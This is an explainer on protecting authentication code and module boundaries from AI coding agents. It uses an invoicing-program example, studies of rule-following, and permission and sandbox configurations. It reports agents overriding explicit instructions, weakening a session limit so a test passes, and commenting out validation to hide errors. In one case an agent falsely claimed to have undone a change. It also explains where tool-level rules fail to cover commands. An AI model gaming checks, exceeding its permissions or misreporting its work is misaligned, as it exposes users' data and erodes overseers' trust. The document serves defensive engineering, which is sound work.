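# Enforcing module boundaries and authentication flows against AI-generated code changes

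## Module boundaries, login checks and how a coding agent can break them

A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (the folder holding a program's files and their change history), edits files and runs commands to finish a programming task. Developers once asked such models for the next line of code, but now give them whole tasks to plan, carry out and submit. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites an estimate that by early 2026 between 22% and 29% of active projects on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, showed traces of agent use. A few teams have gone much further. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product inside OpenAI for which the company's agent, Codex, wrote all the code, including the tests and the configuration of the automated checks.

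A coding agent can edit the files that decide who is logged in and what each user may see. A mistake there can let one customer read another's data even while every page works and every test passes. Teams try to prevent this by restricting what the agent may do, inspecting the code it submits, or designing the program so that the mistake is hard to make. Most of these methods are older than coding agents and rest on a few ideas from ordinary software engineering.

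### Modules and what they hide

A module is a part of a program with a specific responsibility, such as storing data or drawing pages. Its interface is the set of functions that other modules may call. One module depends on another if it uses that module. In most languages, a file declares this with an import, a line near the top that makes the other module's code available. A module boundary limits which modules may use which others, and through what interface. A program's dependency graph shows every module as a point and every use as an arrow.

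The classic argument for dividing programs this way comes from David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), which compared two ways of splitting up the same small program. The program took lines of text, rotated each one by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and printed all the rotations in alphabetical order. The conventional split had a module for each step (reading, rotating, sorting and printing), plus a controller, and these modules shared the in-memory tables that held the text. In the other split, a single module stored the lines, and the other modules could reach the text only by calling its functions, such as one that returned a given character of a given word in a given line.

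Parnas then listed changes that a team would probably want to make later. One was to stop packing four characters into each unit of memory. That change required editing every module under the conventional split, but only the storage module under the other. Parnas concluded that a team should begin with the design decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change, and design each module to hide one such decision from the others.

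Parnas wanted groups to be able to work separately with little need to talk, and programmers to be able to rework or study one module without touching the rest. Security was not among the benefits he had in mind, but hiding helps with it too. If only one module can reach the stored data, a check on who may see the data has to be right in far fewer places.

### Logging in, and being allowed

Authentication establishes who is making a request. The US standards agency NIST defines it as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. Authorization decides whether the requester may do what the request asks, which NIST describes as granting or denying access rights. A request can pass authentication and still fail authorization, as when a bank customer who has proved their identity asks to see a neighbour's statement.

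After a login, the server issues a session secret, a long random string that the browser sends back with each later request so that the user doesn't have to enter a password for every page. The secret usually travels in a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser stores for the site. In many systems, anyone who obtains the secret can act as the user until it expires. NIST's *Session Management* therefore requires the server to create the secret in direct response to a login and to stop accepting it after a set time. One time limit applies to the whole session, and another ends it after a period of inactivity, because the user may have walked away without logging out. The server must track both limits itself, since NIST does not allow it to rely on the cookie's expiry date. The authentication flow is the series of steps from login to a verified identity that later code relies on.

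Login and permission checks also fail at different rates. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), from the software security foundation OWASP, ranks broken access control first. This category covers faults that let users reach data or actions they are not entitled to. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had at least one such weakness, though OWASP cautions that its data mostly cover what automated tests can find. Authentication failures rank seventh, and OWASP thinks the spread of standard login frameworks is helping. This makes sense because login works much the same way everywhere, so a team can use ready-made code, whereas the rules for who may see which record differ from program to program.

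### How a change reaches the main code

An agent, like a human programmer, normally works on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main code unchanged. The diff shows which lines the branch adds, removes or alters relative to the main code. A pull request is a proposal to merge the branch into the main code, and GitHub's *About pull requests* describes it as where colleagues discuss the diff line by line. An automated build check is a program that runs on the proposed change, typically to build the software, run its tests or scan it for known faults, and reports whether the change passed.

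A failed check or a reviewer's objection blocks a change only if a merge gate enforces it. A merge gate is a condition that a change must meet before it joins the main code. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists the conditions an administrator can turn on, including that named checks pass, that a minimum number of reviewers approve, and that the designated owner of the affected code approves.

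### An invoicing program

Take a small company that lets its customers see their invoices online. Its program has four modules. `web` receives requests and draws pages, `auth` handles logins and sessions, `billing` contains the rules about invoices, and `storage` reads and writes the invoice database. The team allows three dependencies:

```
web      →  auth
web      →  billing
billing  →  storage
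```

`auth` keeps its own list of sessions and does not use `storage`. All the dependencies run one way, which Parnas counted as a separate advantage from information hiding. The company could replace `web` with a phone app without changing the lower modules.

Suppose Dana, who does the books for a bakery, opens invoice 1041.

1. Dana's browser sends the request to `web`, with the session cookie it received at login.
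2. `web` passes the cookie to `auth`. `auth` finds the secret in its list, confirms that neither time limit has run out, and returns a verified user: Dana, account 12.
3. `web` calls `billing` with the verified user and the invoice number.
4. `billing` fetches invoice 1041 from `storage` and compares the account on the invoice with Dana's. Both are 12, so it returns the invoice. If the invoice had carried account 31, `billing` would have refused.
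5. `web` turns the invoice into a page.

Authentication happens in step 2, and authorization, which depends on it, happens in step 4. If `auth` returned the wrong user, `billing` would give the invoice to the wrong person even though its own comparison was correct.

The team has three rules for this program.

- The change rule: nobody changes `auth` without the security team's approval.
- The structure rule: `web` does not import `storage`.
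- The behaviour rule: the program sends an invoice only to the account that owns it.

Real projects write down rules much like the second rule. Ghimire and Damian quote one that bars code in a project's `core` folder from importing anything from its `adapters` folder.

Checking each rule requires different information. The change rule requires the diff and the record of approvals. The finished program isn't enough, because the same code could result from an approved or an unapproved edit. The structure rule requires only the code as it stands after the edit, and a tool can read the imports without running the program. The behaviour rule covers what the program does on every possible request, including those nobody has thought to try. Programmers call the structure and behaviour rules invariants because they must stay true through every change, whereas the change rule is a condition on how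 the code changes.

### Three edits

One of the program's tests logs in, moves a simulated clock forward by 45 minutes and then submits a form. The test fails because `auth` ends a session after 30 minutes without activity. A developer asks the agent to get the tests passing, and the agent changes the limit from 30 minutes to 30 days. If this one-line change merges without the security team's approval, it breaks the change rule. It satisfies the other two rules, since `web` imports nothing new and the program still sends each invoice only to a session of the account that owns it. Yet on a shared computer, Dana's session now stays open for a month to whoever sits down next, which the time limit was meant to prevent. The behaviour rule is too narrow to catch this, but the change rule at least requires approval from the security team, who might notice the problem. The edit also leaves the interface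 of `auth` unchanged, so no code that calls it would fail. This fits the results of *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark on which agents made unintended changes inside existing code in up to 59% of cases but seldom altered public interfaces.

*A direct database import.* The developer wants Dana's home page to show the five latest invoices, but `billing` has no function for that. The agent could add one, but it takes the shorter route of importing `storage` into `web` and writing the query there. It correctly filters the query by Dana's account and leaves `auth` untouched, so the change breaks only the structure rule. But `web` now depends on how the database lays out invoices, so a change of layout affects two modules, as in Parnas's conventional split. The code that determines whose invoices to show is also in two places now. If the company later lets accountants see their clients' invoices,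 a programmer has to find both.

*ContextCov* (2026), which turns written project rules into automatic checks, gives a comparable example from the code editor VS Code. An agent asked for a small function to tidy up file paths might put it next to the code that needs it, even though the project's rules require such functions to be in the foundation layer. The paper attributes such violations to agents putting the local task ahead of the overall design. The example is illustrative and doesn't show how often this happens, but the explanation is plausible, and hurried human programmers do the same.

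Customers want to download their invoices as a spreadsheet, so the agent adds an export page to `web` that calls `auth` and turns away anyone who isn't logged in. The page passes the requested invoice numbers to a new function in `billing`, which fetches the invoices from `storage` and returns a file. The function never checks that the invoices belong to the customer's account, so Dana can type in 1042 and download a rival bakery's invoice. The edit leaves `auth` unchanged and uses only allowed imports, so it breaks only the behaviour rule. A test in which Dana exports Dana's own invoices passes. A reviewer can also easily miss the fault, because the account check is simply absent and the page does contain a login check.

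*ABSENTIA* (2026) describes how a fault of this type in OpenReview, the platform on which many machine-learning conferences run peer review, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions in November 2025. Coding agents readily produce such faults. The security firm DryRun had Claude, Gemini and Codex each add features to two applications, a game and a web app, and scanned the code before and after. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, the game started with no known issues and ended with between six and eight, depending on the agent. Broken access control was the most widespread class of fault, and all three agents introduced it in both applications. Mainly, they left sensitive or destructive operations with no login check at all, a cruder fault than the one in the export page. Another firm, Tenzai,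 had five agents build the same three applications from identical prompts. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports that the agents did well against SQL injection, an old attack that smuggles database commands in through a form, but failed on security controls.

| Edit | Change rule (`auth` needs approval) | Structure rule (`web` does not import `storage`) | Behaviour rule (invoice only to its owner) |
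|---|---|---|---|
| Session limit raised to 30 days, no approval | **breaks** | keeps | keeps |
| `web` queries the database directly | keeps | **breaks** | keeps |
| Export page without an ownership check | keeps | keeps | **breaks** |

A team that enforced the first two rules perfectly would still merge the export page, because every check would pass. Code can also satisfy one behaviour rule while breaking another. In a test case from *SecProbe* (2026), the task was to serve files from a vault only to registered callers. The agent improved the code by stopping requests from reaching outside the vault's folder, but an unregistered guest could still fetch the files inside it. In another case, the agent fixed the session checks but left a faulty check on the nonce, a value the server should accept only once.

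Still, the module boundary makes the account check easier to review. If `web` cannot import `storage` directly, a reviewer can check whether the program compares accounts by reading one module. If it can, the reviewer must also search `web`, and search it again after every new page.

### Where a rule can take effect

Between the developer's request and the customer's screen there are six points at which a team can enforce a rule, or try to.

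1. *Instructions.* The agent reads text files that tell it how to work in the repository. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* describes rule files that load only when the agent reads files in a particular folder, so a warning about `auth` could appear just when it matters.
2. *File write.* The software around the model can refuse an edit before it reaches the disk. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers can attach hooks, commands that run at fixed points whether or not the model would have chosen to run them.
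3. *Command.* An agent that cannot edit a file with its editing tool may still change it by running a command, so commands need limits of their own.
4. *Commit.* A commit records a set of edits in the repository's history, and a check can run just before it. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* suggests running ArchUnit tests here, which look for violations of module boundaries.
5. *Merge.* The merge gate can demand a passing check or a particular person's approval.
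6. *Running program.* The program itself can refuse a request, as `billing` does in step 4, and so can the database underneath it.

The change rule has to be enforced by the merge at the latest, because the running program has no information about who approved the last edit to `auth`. The behaviour rule is best enforced at runtime, when the actual request and invoice are both available. Refusing a file write alerts the agent while it can still try something else. A merge gate acts later, but it can run on a server that the agent does not control.

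People working on the problem disagree about which of these points deserves the most trust, though a team can combine several. Some rely on written instructions because they expect an agent that has read a rule to mostly follow it. Others want controls that the model cannot bypass. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, concluded from a test of four agents that a rules file works as advice, while a gate controls what the agent gets. A third group would let the agent edit anything but require a named person to approve changes to protected code. Advocates of structural checks prefer a tool that analyzes the dependency graph on every change. Some designers would rather restructure the program so that code without an access check fails to run or returns nothing. Some researchers think a model can infer unwritten access rules from the code and report where they are not enforced.

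## Written instructions, and how far agents follow them

The cheapest way to protect `auth` is to ask the agent to leave it alone. An instruction file is a text file in the repository, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tells agents how to work there. The software around the model loads the file at the start of each session, because the agent keeps no memory of earlier ones. For the invoicing program, the file might contain these lines:

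```
- Do not change anything in auth/ without the security team's approval.
- web/ must not import storage/. Add a function to billing/ instead.
- Every function in billing/ that returns an invoice must first check
  that the invoice belongs to the requesting user's account.
```

They state the change rule, the structure rule and the behaviour rule in about forty words. Real instruction files tend towards structure rules. Ghimire and Damian cite two surveys that found architecture in roughly 70% of instruction files, and one of the surveys also found that security guidance was rare.

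### The case for relying on the agent

Writing a rule down takes minutes, and the same sentence works in any programming language. Written rules can also cover things that are hard to check automatically. To enforce the third line above, a tool would have to recognise every function that returns an invoice and every form that a comparison of accounts might take. A model can apply the written rule even to an export function added later. Teams can also include reasons in the file. An agent that has read that the session limit protects people on shared computers has reason to leave the limit at 30 minutes and question the failing test. However, in a census that Ghimire and Damian cite, 74% of the directives gave no reason.

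The argument also includes a forecast that if each new model follows instructions better than the last, the same file will protect more each year without further work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) notes that companies that make models and agents recommend such files. Anthropic refines the idea with an option to load a rule only when the agent opens the relevant folder.

Some evidence suggests that agents follow written instructions well. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* examined records of agents' actions and found that they followed the files' instructions, testing and exploring more as a result. The files did not significantly raise the share of tasks that agents completed, but a rule about `auth` can be worth having even if it doesn't make the agent more productive. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) gave models six rules in each of 247 runs and counted 47 failures in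 1,482 checks, or about 3%. Rewording the rules made almost no difference, but going against usual practice lowered compliance by about nine percentage points. The ban on importing `storage` into `web` may well go against usual practice, since many small web applications query the database directly from the page code.

Ghimire and Damian studied 7,480 commits from real projects that touched code covered by a dependency rule (a structure rule about what may import what) in an instruction file. They confirmed new violations in only 14. Five were among the 1,728 commits with visible traces of an agent (0.29%) and nine among the rest (0.16%), a difference that could easily be chance. The rates are low partly because most commits add no import that could break a rule. Violations that reviewers caught before the merge would also usually be missing from the commit history.

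### What agents do when nobody has told them

An agent can break a rule because nobody gave it the rule. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* gives a sense of how far agents stray when a request doesn't say what to leave alone. The benchmark has about 7,400 samples from 115 real repositories, with tasks such as completing a function, moving or deleting a file, and running or testing a function. The researchers ran three open-source agents (OpenHands, smolagents and Agno), each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B, and also ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared each repository before and after the agent's run.

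The benchmark's 59% figure for unrequested edits covers only changes to the docstring, the written description at the top of a function. It comes from OpenHands with GPT-5 on function-completion tasks, where the agent had to write the code below the docstring but should have left the docstring alone. Rewording it is sloppy but doesn't change what the program does. Claude Code did this in about 2% of cases.

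For a protected module, edits to unrelated files matter more. OpenHands made them in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks and up to 30% of tasks that only asked it to run or test a function. The researchers attribute this to its file tool, which handles both reading and writing and keeps write access even when the task doesn't need it. Claude Code changed unrelated files in about 8% of both kinds of task, and smolagents did so in at most 5% of file-management tasks and 11% of run-or-test tasks. Function signatures (a function's name and inputs) changed in under 5% of cases.

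Next, the researchers added written rules to the prompt, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average rate across all eleven kinds of misbehaviour barely changed, rising from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and falling from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. They conclude that agents misuse their tools rather than lack knowledge, and that better prompts won't fix this. Written rules did better against edits to unrelated files, which fell from 15.2% to 10.7% in OpenHands, but failures to do the task itself rose from 40% to 47%, which offset some of the improvement in the average. The rules were also general advice, such as inspecting the surrounding code first. A ban on editing one named folder is easier to follow, and the experiment didn't measure how well that would work.

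In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing an agent that has the project's own rules with one that doesn't. Their benchmark, SWE-Shield, covers 495 issues (reported bugs and requests) from six open-source projects. They searched old code-review discussions for design constraints that reviewers had enforced but tests did not cover, and linked 1,787 such constraints to the issues. In one case from Django, a Python web framework, a locking function was meant to catch one specific error so that existing programs would keep working, but the agent's patch caught a much wider family of errors.

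The agents first worked without being given the constraints. Using the agent program SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke at least one applicable constraint on 37.2% of the larger and harder set of issues, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the same program, did so on 39.9%. Whether a patch passed the tests was almost unrelated to whether it met the constraints. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, never exceeded 0.12 for any agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a patch that both passed the tests and met every applicable constraint on only 22.5% of the issues.

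The researchers then gave each agent the constraints for its issue and asked it to revise the patch. The violation rate fell to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Missing information therefore explains some of the violations, but supplying it removed only about one in six for Claude and one in nine for Gemini. One revised patch reused an existing helper as instructed, but not as the first choice, so the code still used its own version in some cases. Every model except GPT-5 also passed fewer tests after revising.

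I would not read the remaining 30% as pure disobedience.

Three models judged each patch by majority vote. They disagreed with human experts on about a fifth of a sample, so some of the recorded violations are probably judging errors. The agents also received the constraints only after committing to a design, whereas an instruction file is available from the start.

### Rules the agent missed, and rules it overrode

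*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that do have the rules from the start, by putting every rule into the request itself. Its 358 tasks came from 23 repositories, and each had about eight rules modelled on what developers ask of agents in practice. A request might limit edits to one folder, require the agent to reproduce the bug before fixing it, and ask for a new test. Some rules came with an order or a priority. The researchers ran ten models in two agent programs, OpenCode and Cline, and checked both the final code and the record of the agent's actions.

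Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline did best, satisfying 70.1% of the individual rules and passing every item on the checklist in 19.0% of tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode came second, passing every item in 12.3%. Under this all-or-nothing score, a task fails if the final report is incomplete, just as it does if the agent makes a forbidden edit. A task also fails if the agent correctly breaks a lower-priority rule to follow a higher-priority one. The scores by category are more useful for judging the risk to `auth`. Averaged over seven models, agents followed 67% of the rules on what they could change and 69% of those on security and dangerous operations, though the second figure is based on only 49 rules. They followed 41% of the reporting rules, the lowest share of any category.

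A model then labelled 20,726 of the failures by likely cause. In 38.2%, the agent seemed to have missed the rule entirely. In 21.9%, it seemed to have overridden the rule in favour of something else, typically the quickest working fix. Most of the rest were partial compliance or misunderstandings. Missed rules were the largest group for workflow and testing, but overridden rules were the largest for limits on what to edit. If these labels are right, a reminder at the moment of editing would help with missed rules but do less for overridden ones, where the agent has the rule and acts against it. However, the model inferred the labels from each rule and the judge's reasoning, so they don't establish what caused a failure.

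The agent program also affects how many rules a model follows. Given the same tasks and rules, GPT-5.4-Mini satisfied 58.5% of checklist items in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline.

The more rules an agent is given, the more likely it is to break at least one. An agent that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, follows all of twenty rules only 36% of the time. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) estimated how many constraints a model can be given and still satisfy all of them 90% of the time. Most models could handle one or two, and the best, GPT-5.5, about six. In practice, failures are less evenly spread across tasks than this arithmetic assumes. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 69% of items on lists of about ten. If failures were independent and all lists equally long, it would have passed every item on about 3% of tasks, but it did so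 on 19%. A team can therefore expect some jobs to follow every rule and others to break several.

Agents also follow instructions less reliably in long sessions, especially prohibitions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested twelve models on both prohibitions and requirements. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 20% at the twenty-fifth, yet it always included a required incident number. Some other models showed little or no decline, and results for bullet points may not carry over to a ban on editing `auth`, but the finding is relevant because most protective rules are prohibitions. By contrast, Ghimire and Damian cite a study in which negative rules such as "do not refactor unrelated code" were the most helpful ones in an instruction file. Both findings could hold if bans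 work well early in a session and weaken later, which would favour reloading the rule when the agent opens the protected folder.

### Cases that users reported

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) started with 16,586 issues on the public trackers of 13 coding models and tools, and confirmed by hand 547 safety failures from everyday use. The most common type was disregarding an explicit instruction, which agents did in 221 of the failures (40%).

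One developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then reported that it had undone the change when it hadn't. In another case, an agent cleared an error about mismatched data types by commenting out the validation logic and leaving placeholder notes. Commenting out keeps the lines in the file but stops them from running. If those lines were the account check in `billing`, the error would disappear and Dana could open any customer's invoice. Al Hasan and Biswas found 13 cases in which an agent hid a failure instead of repairing it.

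Agents broke 125 of the instructions while fixing bugs, more than during any other task. The trouble in the earlier session limit example also began with a failing test, although bug fixing may simply be what developers ask for most. The catalogue can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because nobody files an issue about a session that went well. Asking the agent whether it followed the rules is a poor safeguard, because in 86 of the catalogued incidents the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had.

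### When the file is wrong about the code

In the cases so far, the written rule was correct. Ghimire and Damian checked whether instruction files in 3,346 open-source projects describe those projects correctly. Of 41,090 statements about the location of a file or folder, they estimate that only 2.2% were wrong.

Dependency rules were less reliable. Of the 184 that a program could check, 33 (18%) were already broken when they were written, and nearly all of these stayed broken. The true share is probably higher, since the checker missed a violation in 5 of 40 sampled rules that appeared to hold. For 26 of the 33, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file. Several of these rules describe how the team wants the code to be. For example, one project bans a standard data-format library from its business code, which imported it 107 times.

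An agent working there sees one instruction not to use the library and 107 examples of its use. The invoicing program would have the same problem if a few old pages in `web` still queried `storage` directly, because an agent adding a page might copy them. Ghimire and Damian suggest stating the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change, for example that the old report pages still import `storage` and that no new page may. A team that converts its rules into automatic checks, as ContextCov does, would find the old violations on the first run. It is still unclear whether such contradictions mislead agents, since 14 new violations are too few to tell.

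### What the rules cost

Rules can also make the work itself harder. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents repeatedly build the same web service, which handled users, articles and comments, from an empty repository. At first, the agents had to use a given web framework but could organise the code as they liked. The researchers then added up to three structural requirements: four layers with dependencies running one way, a particular database, and a particular library for accessing it. They tested every version with the same 291 assertions, each a single expectation about the service's responses.

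Among the eight setups that did reasonably well without the extra requirements, the share of assertions passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points from the first level to the last. GPT-5.2 dropped from 78% to 48%, and MiniMax M2.5 in OpenHands dropped from 96% to 79%.

Module boundaries do not account for all of this. For three of the models, the first added requirement was the layering alone. MiniMax M2.5 did slightly better with it in both agent programs, while Kimi K2.5 fell from 85% to 71% and GPT-5.2 from 78% to 49%. These figures are noisy, since each rests on only twelve runs and GPT-5.2 dropped to 27% at the next level before recovering to 48%. A real database also gives an agent more to get wrong, and faults in the code that handles data caused about 45% of the logic failures across the study.

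By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that adding their rules changed the share of completed tasks by less than one percentage point on average. Many of those rules limit what an agent may touch or how it should proceed, and an agent can ignore them and still finish the task. The change rule for `auth` is of this kind, while a layering rule can require extra code, such as the new function in `billing` that the home page needed.

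The form of a rule may also matter. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment called CodeSpec, in which the pass rate on complex tasks was 71.8% when the intended architecture was given as programs that check the code, and 43.8% when it was given as text.

### Whether better models will be enough

The forecast that better models will make instructions sufficient has mixed support. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, agents that completed more tasks also kept more rules, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. DeepSeek-V3.2 in OpenCode passed 38.5% of checklist items, and Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline passed 69.0%. Yu and colleagues saw much less improvement. With the same agent program, the test pass rate ranged from 13% to 43% depending on the model, but the share of patches that met every applicable constraint ranged only from 39% to 50%, probably because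 the agents in this comparison had not seen the constraints. Better models seem to improve much more at following rules they have read than at guessing rules they haven't, which is a reason to write rules down whatever else the team does.

The tests also trail the models that teams now use.

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 |
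| Dente and colleagues, May 2026 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5, two Qwen3 models, Devstral Small |
| *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Coder-30B |
| Zhu and colleagues, October 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, two Qwen 3.5 models |

None of these figures covers Claude Opus 5.5, which Ghimire and Damian already used as a research assistant in their study. The newest models probably break fewer rules than they suggest, but how many fewer is unknown.

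Even at the 0.29% violation rate that Ghimire and Damian observed, a team that merges 50 agent-assisted commits a day into code covered by a rule would see about one new violation a week. A layering violation is a nuisance that somebody can clean up later, but a single violation of the account check in `billing` can expose every customer's invoices.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* proposes changing what the agent can do. The researchers gave agents narrower tools, such as one that can edit only a single function, and had a second model pick the tools and written rules for each task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, average misbehaviour fell from 12.8% to 6.1% in smolagents and from 18.2% to 12.3% in OpenHands, far more than written rules alone had achieved. But OpenHands still had its ordinary file editor and command line, and agents could use either to change files that the narrow tools would not have let them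 edit.

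## Closing protected files to the agent

A team can close the protected files to all of the agent's tools at once, rather than restricting each tool separately. If nothing the agent runs can write to the `auth` folder, the folder stays protected even when the agent misses the instruction, misreads it or puts passing a test ahead of it.

Let D be the set of files that an edit would change and P the set of protected files. The software refuses the edit whenever the two sets share a file:

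```
refuse if D ∩ P ≠ ∅
```

For the invoicing program, P contains every file under `auth/`. The edit that raised the session limit to 30 days changes one of those files, so the software refuses it. The software only compares file paths, so the same edit always gets the same result, however good the agent's reasons seem. It also refuses the edit before the agent builds on it, whereas a reviewer who rejects the edit at the merge may have to throw away that later work.

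Dhuri tested a refusal of this kind on a small scale. A filter in front of a mock web service blocked and logged requests to forbidden addresses, with no model involved in the decision. Agents tried to cross a boundary in five of the 90 steps behind the filter, and it blocked all 11 of their requests. Two of the five attempts came from runs in which the agent had a rules file. Forbidden requests reached the service in seven of the 45 runs without the filter, where agents had only a neutral text file. The numbers are small, and one agent program made all five blocked attempts. The filter guarded web requests rather than files, but a file lock relies on the same kind of comparison against a list.

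### Rules in the agent's software

A model can access a disk only through the program around it. The model outputs a request to use a tool, such as one that edits a file or runs a command, and the program carries it out. A permission rule is a setting in that program, not in the model, that allows or refuses an action.

Claude Code's deny rules block an action, its ask rules pause for the developer's approval, and its allow rules let the action proceed without a prompt. Claude Code checks them in that order and applies the first match. Anthropic notes that a more specific rule gets no priority, so a team that denies edits to all of `auth` cannot use an allow rule to reopen `auth/messages`. This is inconvenient, but developers can tell whether a deny rule holds without reading the allow rules. A deny rule in the project's settings beats an allow rule in a developer's own settings. An organisation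 can also put the rule in managed settings, which developers' settings cannot override.

The rule for the invoicing program is `Edit(/auth/**)`. `Edit` covers all the built-in tools that edit files, and the two asterisks match files at any depth. In the project's settings, the leading slash stands for the project folder. In a developer's personal settings, the same rule refers to a folder beside those settings and protects nothing in the project. Claude Code also accepts `Write(/auth/**)` but never checks edits against it. Because the notation is easy to get wrong, a new rule is worth testing by asking the agent to add a comment to a protected file.

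One file can also have more than one path. A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to a file or folder elsewhere. Claude Code checks both the path the model requested and the file it leads to. A deny rule applies if either one matches, but an allow rule applies only if both do.

A hook can use a program instead of a pattern to decide whether to block a tool call. Before the call, Claude Code passes the hook the tool's name and inputs, including the file path. If the hook exits with code 2, Claude Code cancels the call and passes the hook's error message to the model. Anthropic provides a sample script that compares the path with a short list of protected names.

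A hook is a program, so it can check more than the file's path. For example, it could look up whether the security team has opened `auth` for the current task. It can also return a reason when it blocks an action, so that the agent can report the conflict to the developer instead of trying again. A hook can block an action in every permission mode, including the one that skips prompts, but it cannot allow an action that a deny rule forbids.

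But hooks can have bugs. If the script crashes with some other error code, Claude Code normally reports the error and lets the edit proceed, unless the team has configured that hook to block on failure. The sample script also looks for each protected name anywhere in the path, so a team that added `auth/` to its list would also block edits to `web/oauth/`. A deny rule is a simpler and less error-prone way to ban edits to a single folder.

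### Why the makers recommend a sandbox underneath

Agents do much of their work by running commands that build the program, test it or install other people's code. A command starts a process, which may start others. A request to an editing tool specifies the file to change, but when the agent runs a command, the software has only the command's text and cannot always determine which files the resulting processes will write.

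Claude Code applies its `Edit` rules to the file commands it recognises, but Anthropic warns that the rules do not cover every process a command starts. To cover those processes, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a process and everything it starts can read or write. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a UT Austin lecture, also notes that tool-layer rules govern tool calls but not the processes they start.

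A sandbox does not have to predict D. Every program already relies on the operating system to write its files, so the operating system can refuse a write when it happens. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), which trains agents to work through commands, states the guarantee formally. If W is the set of places where writing is allowed, then

```
writes(process and all its descendants) ⊆ W
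```

If the team leaves every protected file out of W, no process in the sandbox can change one, whether or not anyone understood the command. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* states that the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

OpenAI's Codex uses a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands on a developer's machine can normally write only inside certain folders, called writable roots, which include the project folder and temporary folders. Within each root, Codex keeps a few subfolders and their contents read-only, including `.git`, which holds the change history, and `.codex`, which holds Codex's configuration. If `.codex` were writable, the agent's commands could edit the settings meant to restrict them.

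A team can add its own read-only folders with a permission profile, a feature still in beta. This one closes `auth`:

```toml
default_permissions = "protect-auth"

[permissions.protect-auth]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.protect-auth.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"auth" = "read"
```

The `extends` line starts from a built-in profile that makes the project writable but keeps `.git` and `.codex` read-only. The last line lets commands read the files in `auth` but not create, change, rename or delete them. Using `deny` here would be a mistake because it would also block reading, and an agent that cannot read the functions in `auth` will struggle to call them correctly from `web`.

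In OpenAI's *Permissions*, a narrower entry overrides a broader one, which is the opposite of Claude Code's approach. Adding `"auth/messages" = "write"` would reopen that folder and leave the rest of `auth` closed. This is more flexible, but anyone confirming that `auth` is closed has to check the whole profile for exceptions. If the operating system cannot enforce the profile, Codex does not run the command.

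Claude Code's sandbox covers commands and the processes they start, but not the built-in editing tools, which run inside Claude Code itself, so a team also needs permission rules. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff that a control on one of these routes to a file does not automatically cover the other. `Edit` deny rules can cover both, because Claude Code adds their paths to the sandbox's restrictions. However, developers have to turn the sandbox on, and it does not run directly on Windows. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for Apple computers, reports anecdotally that most users of coding agents do not run a sandbox.

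### Two edits to the invoicing program

The following configuration for Claude Code combines a deny rule with the sandbox. The team saves it as `.claude/settings.json` in the repository, so every developer gets a copy.

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Edit(/auth/**)", "Edit(/.claude/**)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
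  }
}
```

The rule for `/.claude/**` protects the configuration file. With `failIfUnavailable`, Claude Code will not start if the sandbox cannot run. Without this setting, it would show a warning and run commands outside the sandbox. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false removes the option to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox with the developer's approval.

Suppose the developer again asks the agent to make the failing session-limit test pass.

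1. The model asks the editing tool to change 30 minutes to 30 days in `auth/session.py`, so D contains that one file.
2. Claude Code compares the path with the deny rules and finds that it matches `Edit(/auth/**)`. It refuses without checking any ask or allow rules.
3. The file stays as it was, and the model receives the refusal. Ideally, the agent now tells the developer that the test conflicts with the session limit and asks which of the two is wrong.

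If a process started by a command had tried to change the file instead, the operating system would have blocked the write, because the same path is on the sandbox's list.

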